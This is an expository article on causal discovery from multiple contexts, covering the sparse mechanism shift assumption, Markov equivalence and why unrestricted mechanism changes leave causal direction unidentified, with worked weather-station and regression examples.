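# The sparse causal mechanism shift assumption, and why data from many contexts are uninformative when mechanisms may change without restriction

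## Causal mechanisms, contexts and the limits of a single dataset

Causal discovery is the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to infer from data which variables cause which. Experiments are the most reliable way to find out, but many would be unethical or impossible, and researchers must then use measurements of a system that nobody has manipulated. A single dataset of this kind usually leaves some causal directions undetermined. Researchers therefore also use data on the same system from several settings, such as different countries or hospitals, and make assumptions about how the system may differ between them. One such assumption, sparse mechanism shift, is that only some of the processes that generate the variables change from one setting to the next.

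*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with weather stations. Each station has an altitude A and an average annual temperature T, and the two are correlated, presumably because altitude affects temperature. Datasets from Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, P(A), and therefore different joint distributions, P(A, T). But the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(T | A), should be nearly the same in both countries, since it reflects the physics of the atmosphere.

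An invented example shows the asymmetry. In both countries, the temperature is 12 °C minus 6 °C for every kilometre of altitude, plus a normally distributed local deviation with a standard deviation of 3 °C. Altitudes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 km, around a mean of 0.5 km in Austria and 1 km in Switzerland. A station at 1 km has an expected temperature of 6 °C in either country, but a station at 6 °C has an expected altitude of 750 metres in Austria and 1,000 metres in Switzerland. The average temperature also differs (9 °C in Austria and 6 °C in Switzerland). So if the two countries are described by P(A) and P(T | A), only P(A) differs between them, but if they are described by P(T) and P(A | T), both distributions differ, although both descriptions of the data are correct.

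### Graphs, mechanisms and contexts

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Each variable X_j is generated by an assignment, X_j := f_j(parents of X_j, U_j), where f_j is a function and U_j is a noise term for everything else that affects X_j. The function and the distribution of the noise together determine the conditional distribution P(X_j | parents of X_j), which is called the variable's mechanism. The mechanism of a variable without parents, like altitude, is its own distribution P(A). Under this definition, a change in the noise distribution is a change in the mechanism, but Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, use the word only for the function, so a mechanism can stay fixed while the noise distribution changes.

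If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn).

This is the causal factorization. The rules of probability also let us take the variables in any order and condition each on those that follow, so P(T) × P(A | T) equals P(A) × P(T | A). But the factors P(T) and P(A | T) don't correspond to real processes, because no process produces an altitude from a temperature. Schölkopf and colleagues call such non-causal factorizations entangled, because a change in a single mechanism will typically change many or all of their factors.

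It matters which factorization is the causal one because that determines what happens when someone intervenes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, describe two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. Either gene can be used to predict the trait, but knocking out gene A reduces it and knocking out gene B has no effect on it.

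A knock-out is a hard intervention because it sets a variable to a fixed value, so the variable no longer depends on its parents. Some definitions also count an intervention as hard if it replaces the mechanism with a new random one that ignores the parents. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may keep the dependence on the parents. For example, a drug might only weaken a gene's response to its regulators.

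A context is a setting in which researchers observe the system and within which the mechanisms stay fixed; many papers call it an environment or domain. Contexts can be experimental conditions, but they need not be. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, consider whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. Their contexts include the periods before and after a government bans certain games, and schools with and without measures against aggression. Montagna and Locatello point to natural experiments in economics, such as New Jersey raising its minimum wage while Pennsylvania did not. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, treat every context as the result of soft interventions on one shared causal graph, with hard interventions as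 a special case. The researcher does not know which mechanisms the interventions changed. Switzerland, for example, can be treated as Austria after a soft intervention on altitude, even though nobody intervened. Because the graph is assumed to be the same in every context, a variable keeps the same parents however much the form of its dependence on them changes.

### What one dataset leaves open

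A causal graph is reflected in a single dataset mainly as conditional independences. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3, for example, X1 and X3 are correlated because X1 influences X3 through X2. But they are independent given X2, which means that once X2 is known, X1 does not help predict X3.

Reversing both arrows in the chain X1 → X2 → X3 gives X1 ← X2 ← X3, which implies the same independence, and no dataset from one context can distinguish the two graphs. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, derive this from Bayes' rule. The joint distribution of the first chain is the product of P(X1), P(X2 | X1) and P(X3 | X2). Since P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) = P(X1, X2) = P(X2) × P(X1 | X2), the first two factors can be replaced with P(X2) and P(X1 | X2), which turns the chain into the fork X1 ← X2 → X3. The same step applied to X2 and X3 turns the fork into the reversed chain.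 With suitably chosen conditionals, each of the three graphs can therefore produce any distribution that the others can.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. The two chains and the fork make up one such class. The collider X1 → X2 ← X3 does not belong to it, because its X1 and X3 are independent but become dependent once X2 is known. In general, Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked. A single dataset may therefore reveal the direction of a few links or of none. For example, if three variables are all linked to one another, the graph implies no conditional independences, so the direction of every link remains undetermined.

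Graphs in the same Markov equivalence class can imply very different effects of an intervention. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives a linear example with normally distributed variables, in which X2 equals b times X1 plus noise and X3 equals c times X2 plus noise. If the chain X1 → X2 → X3 is the true graph, raising X1 by one unit raises X3 by bc on average. If the true graph is the fork X1 ← X2 → X3 or the reversed chain X1 ← X2 ← X3, raising X1 has no effect on X3. All three graphs fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would only give a more accurate estimate of a distribution that all three can produce.

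The problem is worse with two variables, because a non-trivial conditional independence needs at least three. Any joint distribution of X and Y can be factored as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), and each factorization corresponds to a possible causal system. In the system where X causes Y, X is drawn from P(X), a noise value U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of X, and Y is the value below which a fraction U of the distribution P(Y | X) lies. This system reproduces the joint distribution exactly, and swapping X and Y in the construction gives a system where Y causes X that also reproduces it.

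In the invented example of the Austrian stations, altitude in kilometres equals 1.25 minus one twelfth of the temperature, plus a normal deviation of about 350 metres that is independent of temperature. This equation describes the Austrian data perfectly, and nothing in those data rules out the incorrect causal reading, in which warming a station would lower the ground beneath it.

A correlation can also come from a common cause. Across European countries, the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate. Schölkopf and colleagues list three explanations: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, affects both. Each explanation allows the same distributions over storks and births. Most people readily reject the first two, but they rely on what they know about storks to do so.

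### The assumptions that narrow the choice

A causal feature, such as the direction of an arrow, is identifiable if the distributions of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. In Ni's version, every model that satisfies the assumptions and yields the same observed distribution must agree on the feature. The definition treats the distribution as known exactly, as if the sample were infinite, so collecting more samples from the same distributions cannot make a feature identifiable. Identifiability also depends on the assumptions. An arrow's direction may be unidentifiable under weak assumptions but identifiable under stronger ones, in which case the result is only as reliable as the stronger assumptions.

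Two assumptions recur in nearly all of this work. The first, causal sufficiency, is that every common cause of the measured variables is itself measured. It fails in the computer games example if an unmeasured genetic predisposition towards violence makes some pupils both fond of such games and aggressive at school. Perry and colleagues describe it as a strong assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it holds in a school, a hospital or an economy.

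Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from a numerical coincidence. Suppose X1 raises X3 by two units through X2 and lowers it by two units directly. The effects cancel, so X1 and X3 are independent, and a method that infers the graph from independences will wrongly indicate that X1 has no effect on X3. Exact cancellation is very unlikely unless something has tuned the effects. Near-cancellation is much less unusual, and Ni notes that finite-sample guarantees often have to assume that the relevant associations stay some distance from zero.

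Even under both assumptions, conditional independence identifies the causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class. To choose within a class from one dataset, researchers restrict the form of the mechanisms. One well-known restriction, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, is that effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. If X causes Y linearly, regressing Y on X leaves only the noise of Y, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves a mixture of both noises, and Y is a mixture of the same two. Two such mixtures can be independent only if the noises are normal, as they were in the Austrian model, which is why it could be reversed. With any other noise, the residual depends on Y, which shows that the direction is wrong.

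Another restriction is that all the noise terms have the same variance, so a variable without parents varies least. This works for normal noise, but whether the variances are equal depends on the units. Recording altitude in metres instead of kilometres multiplies its variance by a million without changing the physics. Such restrictions are useful when there is independent reason to believe them, but it is not clear how often there is.

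### Independent mechanisms

The relationships between a system's mechanisms are another source of information. The principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Schölkopf and colleagues state it, is that the process that generates the variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". "Inform" and "influence" express separate claims.

The claim about influence is that changing one mechanism does not change another. If the Swiss moved all their weather stations uphill, that would change P(A) but not P(T | A). The claim about information is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. A complete list of the altitudes of Swiss stations would not help us work out how fast air cools with height. To make the second claim exact, Schölkopf and colleagues encode each mechanism as a string of bits and count two mechanisms as independent if compressing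 their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

Independence of the mechanisms is different from independence of the variables, though the two are easily confused. In the invented example, altitude and temperature are strongly dependent, with a correlation of about −0.7, while the mechanisms P(A) and P(T | A) are independent in both senses. A mechanism linking two variables would normally produce a strong dependence between them.

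The claim about information can sometimes determine the causal direction within a single dataset. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an idealised case in which Y is a strictly increasing, noise-free function of X. If the distribution of X is unrelated to the shape of the function, values of Y tend to concentrate where the function rises slowly. The distribution of Y then contains information about the inverse function, from Y to X, which identifies Y as the effect. However, few real relations are free of noise, and the general definition in terms of compression has little direct use because no algorithm can compute the shortest compression of an arbitrary string.

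The claim about influence concerns what happens under change, and nothing changes within a single context, so the claim is useful only with data from several contexts. In the example of Mooij and colleagues, suppose that playing time and aggression both fall after the ban on violent games. If the ban affects aggression only through playing time, and no hidden predisposition drives both playing time and aggression, pupils who play for a given number of hours will be equally aggressive before and after the ban. If there is such a predisposition, pupils who still play that much despite the ban will tend to have more of it, and their aggression will differ from that of pupils who played that much before it. Equal aggression at equal hours is therefore evidence that the games cause the aggression, assuming faithfulness and that neither gaming nor aggression brought about the ban.

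But the comparison depends on the ban not having changed the mechanism that leads from playing time to aggression. If the schools had also changed their discipline in the same month, the two groups could differ whatever the true graph was. The principle of independent mechanisms allows this, since every mechanism can change at once for unrelated reasons. If one dataset can't determine the causal direction, we need to know when several datasets from different contexts can.

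## What it means for mechanisms to change sparsely

Data from several contexts can reveal a causal direction if some mechanisms change between the contexts while others stay the same. Economists used this idea decades before anyone named it. Today's versions are all called "sparse", but they differ a good deal in how much change they allow.

### From Simon to the named hypothesis

Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1953 considered how to choose between two causal orders that fit the same data. In one order, X is only noise, X = U_X, and Y = θX + U_Y. In the other, Y is only noise and X = δY + V, where V is a new noise term, independent of Y, and

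δ = θ var(U_X) / (θ² var(U_X) + var(U_Y)).

Suppose that the first order is the true one, that θ is 1 and that both noise variances are 1. If the variance of X then triples, only the variance of U_X changes in the true order. In the reversed order all three parameters change: the variance of Y rises from 2 to 4, and δ and the variance of V both rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

Simon proposed looking for experiments, controlled or natural, that change one distribution but not the other. If an event changes the distribution of X given Y but not the distribution of Y, then Y causes X. Later writers call this the invariance criterion, because it selects the causal order that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Hoover applied it in 1990 to economic series such as employment and the money supply, using tax reforms and labour disputes as the interventions.

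Tian and Pearl (2013) formally define a mechanism change in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, first presented in 2001. A mechanism change at a variable alters the probabilities in that variable's mechanism and leaves every other mechanism as it was. The variable keeps its parents, and fixing it to one value is a special case. Tian and Pearl study a series of such changes, each at a single variable, so every context differs from the previous one in exactly one mechanism. This is the sparsest possible change, but it is guaranteed only between consecutive contexts. In a system of four variables, the first and last contexts share no mechanisms after four successive changes at different variables.

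In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) allow one or a few mechanisms to change at once. They stress that the change is sparse only in a suitable factorization, as it was for the Austrian and Swiss weather stations. Their method infers the causal direction by comparing how quickly models built on each factorization adapt to new data.

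The name comes from Schölkopf and colleagues. Their Sparse Mechanism Shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution tend to appear in a sparse or local way in the causal factorization, so that they "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". They present it as a consequence of the principle of independent mechanisms, but it does not strictly follow, since that principle allows all the mechanisms to change at once. The words "small", "tend" and "usually" also allow an unspecified number of exceptions, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute and too vague to use in a theorem.

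### Four mechanisms in six countries

Counting changes requires choosing which contexts to compare. Suppose weather stations in six countries record altitude, temperature, snow depth and the fuel that nearby households burn for heating. Altitude affects temperature, and temperature affects both snow depth and heating. Each mechanism has a baseline form, a, and one or two other forms, b and c. For example, the stations in countries 1 and 5 are at higher altitudes than in the baseline. Houses are better insulated in country 4, and fuel is more expensive in country 6.

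| Mechanism | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Country 5 | Country 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | b | a | a | a | b | a |
| Temperature, given altitude | a | b | a | a | c | a |
| Snow depth, given temperature | a | a | b | a | a | b |
| Heating, given temperature | a | a | a | b | a | c |
| Number changed from baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each country differs sparsely from the baseline, in one or two of the four mechanisms (the table's columns), but every mechanism differs from the baseline in two of the six countries (its rows). A researcher who pooled the six datasets and looked for mechanisms that vary with the country would therefore find that all four do. Perry and colleagues warn that pooling can turn sparse differences between pairs of contexts into dense shifts in this way.

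The baseline is also not among the data, since no country has form a throughout. A researcher can only compare countries with each other, which gives 15 pairs. Two pairs differ in one mechanism, eight in two and four in three, while countries 5 and 6 differ in all four. On average, a pair differs in about 2.3 mechanisms, while a country differs from the baseline in 1.3. Pairs usually differ more because each country has its own departures from the baseline. Countries 1 and 5 are an exception, since both have form b for altitude and they differ only in temperature.

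Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, describe each row by a context partition, which groups the contexts that share the same mechanism:

- Altitude: {2, 3, 4, 6}, {1, 5}
- Temperature: {1, 3, 4, 6}, {2}, {5}
- Snow depth: {1, 2, 4, 5}, {3, 6}
- Heating: {1, 2, 3, 5}, {4}, {6}

A partition needs no baseline, and unlike a count of changes, it shows whether a mechanism changes in the same way in different countries. Altitude and temperature both depart from their baseline forms in two countries, but temperature has three groups because it changes differently in countries 2 and 5. Mameche and colleagues also assume that contexts in different groups have different mechanisms. Without this assumption, a partition could separate countries that share the same mechanism.

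Keeping a separate record for each mechanism reduces how much a method has to learn. Rabel and Runge (2026) point out in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* that k changes in separate parts of a graph, each either present or absent, can produce up to 2^k different contexts. With ten such changes, a method that treats each combination as a new system could have to learn as many as 1,024 systems from scratch, even though only ten things change.

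### The exact versions

Perry and colleagues give two conditions, one based on a count and the other on a probability. Mameche and colleagues use a stricter probability condition, and Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, tighten it slightly more. The last column of the next table applies each condition to the six countries, treating the frequencies in the example as the true probabilities.

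| Version | Condition | The six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, count | In each context, at least one mechanism but not all of them differ from the baseline | Met |
| Perry and colleagues, probability | For every mechanism, the probability of differing between two contexts is bounded away from 0 and 1 | Met |
| Mameche and colleagues | Two random contexts differ in a given mechanism with probability below 0.5 | Met by altitude and snow depth (0.44); just missed by temperature and heating (0.50) |
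| Nanavati and colleagues | The same probability lies strictly between 0 and 0.5, and the context partitions are jointly independent | Not met, because temperature and heating are at 0.50 |

Perry and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a "small" number of mechanisms changing in each context, but their formal condition allows any number greater than 0 and less than d, the total number of mechanisms. In a system with 100 mechanisms, it allows 99 to change.

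When changes are counted from an unobserved baseline, the condition rules out nothing about a single pair of contexts. Suppose two contexts of a two-variable system differ in both P(X) and P(Y | X), and the baseline has P(X) from the first context and P(Y | X) from the second. Each context differs from this baseline in exactly one mechanism, so both satisfy the condition, although they have no mechanism in common. Countries 5 and 6 are another example. The condition does restrict pairs when it is applied to changes between observed contexts, which is how Perry and colleagues introduce it. Their result for two variables requires that only one mechanism differs between the contexts compared.

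Their probabilistic version is defined on pairs of contexts. The probability that a mechanism differs between two contexts must be "bounded away from 0 and 1", which means that it stays above some fixed positive number and below some fixed number less than 1. The upper limit can be very high. If each of four mechanisms differs in 90% of pairs, independently of the others, then all four differ in about 66% of pairs, and most comparisons are dense. The remaining third is enough for Perry and colleagues because their theorem lets the number of contexts grow without limit. The lower limit excludes a mechanism that never changes, even though such a mechanism would seem to fit a sparsity assumption.

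Mameche and colleagues allow such a mechanism but require the probability that it differs between two contexts to be below one half. They draw the two contexts independently, so the same one can come up twice. For altitude, the six countries form groups of four and two, so the probability of drawing from different groups is 1 − (16 + 4)/36 = 16/36, or 0.44, which meets the requirement. For temperature, the groups have four, one and one countries, and the probability is 18/36, which is exactly one half and so does not meet it.

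This limit implies that every mechanism has one version that holds in more than half of the contexts. Suppose the groups in a mechanism's partition make up shares q1, q2, … of all contexts. Two random contexts have the same mechanism with probability q1² + q2² + …, and this sum cannot exceed the largest share, because the shares add up to 1. If the sum is above 0.5, the largest share must be too. The converse is false, because with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, most contexts have the same mechanism, but two random contexts still differ with probability 0.56.

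But limiting how often each mechanism changes does not prevent them all from changing together. If countries 1 to 5 were identical and country 6 differed from them in all four mechanisms, each mechanism would differ between two random contexts with probability 10/36, or 0.28, well within the limit. Yet no pair of countries would differ sparsely, since any two would share all four mechanisms or none. To make this pattern unlikely, Mameche and colleagues must also assume that the partitions of different mechanisms are independent. If they are, and each of four mechanisms differs with probability 0.4, all four differ in fewer than 3% of comparisons.

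Nanavati and colleagues combine the two requirements into one assumption and also require every mechanism to change at least occasionally. They apply the assumption to what they call intrinsic shifts, which are changes in the mechanism of any variable, measured or not. If a cause is hidden, the observable conditional distributions may shift more often and may shift together, even though the intrinsic shifts are sparse and independent.

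In a large system, even these stricter versions permit a lot of change. If each of 100 mechanisms has a 0.4 probability of changing between two contexts, 40 will change on average. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) makes a much stricter "one-sparse" assumption, in which each experiment changes the mechanism of a single gene relative to an untreated control. This is reasonable for a well-targeted experiment, but it would be a strong assumption about the difference between two countries.

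A Bayesian version of the assumption comes closest to the meaning of "usually". *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) gives each mechanism an unknown probability of changing in a new context, with a prior that puts most of its weight on small values. A mechanism that changes often is therefore improbable in advance, but enough data can outweigh the prior.

### Neighbouring ideas

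Sparse shifts are different from independent shifts. Sparsity limits how much changes, whereas independence means that the way one mechanism varies across contexts carries no information about how another varies. If each of the six countries had its own distribution of altitudes and its own relation between altitude and temperature, with no connection between the two, the shifts would be independent and dense. If instead only country 6 differs, and differs in everything, each mechanism rarely changes, but the shifts are not independent because all the mechanisms change together. Mameche and colleagues observe that mechanisms that change in every context, or in none, satisfy independence trivially.

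*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) assumes full invariance, which means that every function in the causal system stays fixed across contexts but the noise distributions may vary. For example, all the countries might follow the rule of 12 °C minus 6 °C per kilometre, with a local deviation of 2 °C in one country and 4 °C in another. If a change in the noise counts as a change in the mechanism, every mechanism can shift between contexts even though the functions stay fixed. Some gene perturbation studies model interventions this way, as multiplying the variance of the noise without changing the functions.

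Another assumption keeps one particular mechanism fixed. In the simulations of *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), the mechanism of a chosen target variable never changes, while interventions alter a random fraction of the other mechanisms, always including those of the target's three direct effects. The researcher knows in advance which mechanism is stable, whereas under sparse shifts the researcher knows only that some mechanism is stable, and it may be a different one for each pair of contexts. Assuming that every variable's mechanism is fixed would not help because, as Perry and colleagues note, there would then be no changes to learn from.

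The size of a change does not determine whether it is sparse. Knocking out a gene is a drastic intervention on a single mechanism, and *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* shows how it can shift the average activity of many genes downstream. The change is sparse because it affects only one mechanism, even though the joint distribution changes a lot. A small change can also be dense. Over ten years, a country might move a few of its stations, warm slightly, have somewhat drier winters and insulate some of its houses, which alters all four mechanisms a little.

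The literature does not always distinguish the size of a change from its sparsity. When Bengio and colleagues call a change small, they mean mainly that few parameters need to be relearned, which is closer to sparsity. Schölkopf and colleagues connect the two by hypothesizing that changes that are small in the joint distribution will usually be sparse in the mechanisms. The country that changed over ten years would be an exception. Perry and colleagues point out that such exceptions may do little harm in practice, because a method that counts detected changes can still work if every mechanism changes but only a few change enough for a statistical test to detect.

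Finally, a graph with few arrows is sparse in a different sense, which concerns the graph within one context rather than differences between contexts. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses "sparse mechanism constraints" in this sense, for a penalty on the total strength of the arrows that favours models where each variable has few parents. If three variables are all linked to one another, the graph is dense, but the shift is still sparse when only one of their mechanisms changes. All three distributions may also change at once in the sparsest possible graph, where the variables are unconnected. Perry and colleagues therefore set the density of the graph and the share of changing mechanisms separately in their simulations.

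### Arrows that disappear and changes that only seem to occur

The definitions assume that all contexts share one graph, but an arrow can exist in one context and be absent from another. Rabel and Runge give the example of closing a window, which interrupts heat exchange between a room and the air outside. They also mention damage to electrical insulation, which lets current flow where it could not before.

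Such cases fit the definition if the shared graph contains every arrow that exists in at least one context. Outdoor temperature is then a parent of indoor temperature in every context, even though the distribution of indoor temperature depends on it only when the window is open. Closing the window counts as changing one mechanism, however large the effect. Tian and Pearl use the same convention when they keep the parents fixed but treat setting a variable to a constant as a mechanism change. Under this convention, faithfulness to the shared graph fails in the closed-window data, because the two temperatures are independent despite the arrow between them.

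An arrow that reverses between contexts is a worse problem. In one market, a seller may set the price, and the quantity sold depends on it. In another, the seller brings a fixed quantity, and the price depends on that. A shared graph would need both arrows, which form a cycle, so definitions that assume an acyclic graph do not apply. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) can handle some such graphs, provided that the cycle never occurs within a single context.

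The main concern is that a mechanism can seem to change when it does not. Suppose the season affects temperature, and temperature affects some variable Y, but only above freezing. If winter temperatures in the data never rise above freezing, Y depends on temperature in summer but not in winter. The function that generates Y is the same all year, but the data cover a different range of temperatures in each season.

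Rabel and colleagues distinguish the two situations by defining two graphs for each context. Both graphs include an arrow from X to Y only if the function for Y varies with X when the context is fixed. The descriptive graph is based only on the values that occur in that context, while the physical graph is based on the values that occur in any context. For winter, the arrow from temperature to Y is missing from the descriptive graph but present in the physical one, so the change is merely descriptive. If instead Y equalled X plus noise in one context and noise alone in the other, both graphs for the second context would lack the arrow, and the change would be physical. The closed window is also a physical change.

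Only physical changes to mechanisms should count towards sparsity. Between winter and summer, the mechanism that determines temperature changes, but the mechanism that determines Y does not. But a researcher who fits a separate regression for each season will find that the relation between temperature and Y has changed too, and will conclude that both mechanisms changed, mistaking a sparse shift for a dense one.

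The remedy is to compare mechanisms only at values of the cause that occur in both contexts. If some summer nights are below freezing, the researcher can check whether Y behaves on those nights as it does in winter. If the ranges don't overlap at all, a single function that is flat below zero fits the data on temperature and Y as well as a function that changes with the season. The researcher can sometimes use the rest of the graph to tell these explanations apart. Rabel and colleagues prove that a mechanism can physically lose a parent only if the context acts directly on the mechanism's variable. So if there is independent evidence that the season affects Y only through temperature, the apparent change must be descriptive.

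A mechanism can also seem to change when one context covers only a narrow part of the range observed in another. In a flat country whose stations differ in altitude by at most 50 metres, the rule of 6 °C per kilometre produces temperature differences of at most 0.3 °C, compared with a local deviation of 3 °C. A sample of ordinary size would show no effect of altitude, though the mechanism is the same as in Austria. Rabel and colleagues suggest that restricted ranges may also explain why climate mechanisms expected to be stable often seem to change during droughts and other extremes. At such times, the system occupies only a small part of its normally observed range of states.

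## Why unrestricted change leaves causal structure undetermined

If every mechanism may change freely from one context to the next, data from a thousand contexts leave open the same causal directions as data from one. The argument for this has four premises:

- One causal graph, G, holds in every context, and the measured variables include all their common causes.
- In each context, a variable's mechanism may be any conditional distribution given its parents in G. It need not be related to the other mechanisms or to its own form in other contexts.
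- The researcher does not know the targets, meaning the mechanisms that differ between contexts.
- The researcher assumes nothing about the form of the functions or the noise.

### How an equivalent graph accounts for every context

Graphs in the same Markov equivalence class can produce exactly the same joint distributions. Bayes' rule turned the chain X1 → X2 → X3 into a fork without changing the joint distribution, and Chickering (2013), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, first presented in 1995, extends that step to larger graphs. He calls an arrow X → Y covered if X and Y have the same parents, apart from X itself. If Z is the set of shared parents, P(X | Z) × P(Y | X, Z) and P(Y | Z) × P(X | Y, Z) both equal P(X, Y | Z), so reversing a covered arrow changes two factors but not their product. Chickering proved that a series of such reversals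 can turn any graph into any other graph in its equivalence class.

Let G′ be any graph equivalent to G. The distribution in context 1 is the product of G's mechanisms, so it is also the product of the conditionals P(X_j | parents of X_j in G′), calculated in context 1. Since a mechanism may take any form, these conditionals can serve as the mechanisms of a causal model with graph G′. The same is true in context 2, with different conditionals, and no assumption requires the two sets to be related. Repeating the step for every context gives a causal model with graph G′ that reproduces all the data exactly, however many contexts there are.

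Let M(G) be the set of distributions that G can produce. If mechanisms can change freely across K contexts, G can produce any list of K distributions from M(G). Equivalent graphs have the same M(G), so they can produce the same lists, however large K is. Assuming faithfulness to G in every context makes no difference, because a distribution faithful to G is also faithful to every equivalent graph.

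Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, state that when the intervention targets are unknown, any new context could result from interventions on every variable. The new mechanisms may then be unrelated to the original ones, so data from many contexts are "in fact correlational data" and cannot identify the causal graph beyond its Markov equivalence class.

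The theory of interventions with known targets supports the same conclusion. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018), in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, define which lists of distributions a graph can produce for a given list of targets. Each distribution must factorize according to the graph, and a mechanism that is a target in neither of two contexts must be the same in both. Only the second condition connects the contexts, and it imposes no constraint if every variable is a target. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) gives the resulting test for when data from the unaltered system are also available. Interventions can then distinguish two equivalent graphs only if the graphs differ in the direction of an arrow between a target and a variable that is not a target. If every variable is a target, there is no such arrow.

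### Two readings of the same data

Suppose that X causes Y through Y = bX + noise, and that everything is normally distributed with mean zero. In context 1, the variance of X, the slope b and the noise variance are all 1. In context 2, they are 4, 0.5 and 2. A researcher who reads the system backwards, with Y as the cause and X = aY + noise, obtains these parameters:

- variance of Y = b² × variance of X + noise variance of Y
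- a = b × variance of X / variance of Y
- noise variance of X = variance of X × noise variance of Y / variance of Y

| Reading | Parameter | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Variance of X | 1 | 4 |
| X causes Y | Slope of Y on X | 1 | 0.5 |
| X causes Y | Noise variance of Y | 1 | 2 |
| Y causes X | Variance of Y | 2 | 3 |
| Y causes X | Slope of X on Y | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Y causes X | Noise variance of X | 0.5 | 2.67 |

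Both readings fit perfectly because a normal distribution of two variables with mean zero has three free quantities (two variances and a covariance), and each reading has three parameters to match them. Ten contexts would supply 30 quantities, but each reading would then have 30 parameters, so no equation would be left over to rule out the wrong reading.

In Simon's example, only the variance of X changed in the true order, whereas all three parameters changed in the reversed one. Here all three change in both orders. The sizes of the changes do not identify the true order either, because the premises do not make small changes more likely than large ones, and neither order has uniformly smaller changes. The variance of the cause times the noise variance of the effect is 1 in context 1 and 8 in context 2, whichever variable is the cause, so if one of these variances grows less in the reversed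 order, the other must grow more. In the true order, the variance of X quadruples and the noise variance of Y doubles. In the reversed order, the variance of Y rises by only half, but the noise variance of X rises more than fivefold.

The two causal directions imply different effects of interventions. If someone sets X to 1, the mean of Y is 1 in context 1 and 0.5 in context 2 if X causes Y, but 0 in both contexts if Y causes X. If X is the dose of a drug and Y measures recovery, the drug works in both contexts if X causes Y and in neither if Y causes X. Data from more hospitals where every mechanism differs would not show which direction is correct.

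### Contexts in which nothing changes

Contexts that share all their mechanisms are just as uninformative about direction. If context 2 had the same three parameters as context 1, it would have the same joint distribution and therefore the same conditionals, so no mechanism would change under either causal direction. A thousand patients from each of five identical hospitals are equivalent to 5,000 patients from one of them.

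Perry and colleagues add a variable E, which records the context, to the causal graph, with an arrow from E to each variable whose mechanism changes. If the mechanisms of X and Y both change, then E, X and Y are all linked to one another, and the graph implies no conditional independences that could reveal the direction between X and Y. If neither mechanism changes, E is independent of both variables whichever is the cause. Conditional independences can distinguish the two directions only when exactly one mechanism changes.

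### Prediction in a new context

Many researchers care less about causal direction than about prediction. They want a model trained on data from some contexts to work in another, such as a diagnostic tool trained in one hospital and used in a second. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that if the contexts can differ arbitrarily, there is again no guarantee, whichever predictor is used.

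A learner may have to predict a yes-or-no label in a new context without having any labels from it. If the relation between inputs and labels can change in any way, every case there might be a yes, or every case might be a no. The learner receives the same data in both situations, so it makes the same predictions, and each prediction is right in one situation and wrong in the other. The two error rates therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, no better than tossing a coin.

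Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the same failure can occur under much stronger assumptions. Their learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution Q and unlabelled examples from a target distribution P. It succeeds if its error on the target is close to that of the best classifier in some class H. The paper examines three assumptions about how the source and the target are related:

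- Covariate shift means that the probability of each label given the input is the same in both, P(y | x) = Q(y | x).
- Similar inputs means that a distance d between the two input distributions is small. It equals 2 × the largest difference |Q(A) − P(A)|, where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree.
- Low joint error means that some classifier in H does well on both. The measure is λ, the smallest achievable sum of the source error and the target error.

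The first theorem is that covariate shift and low joint error λ are not enough to guarantee low target error. It applies if, within some region of inputs, the classifiers label more than two distinct sets as 1, and these sets are nested. Then for every ε > 0 there are a source distribution Q and a target distribution P of inputs for which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and keeps λ at or below ε, yet gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

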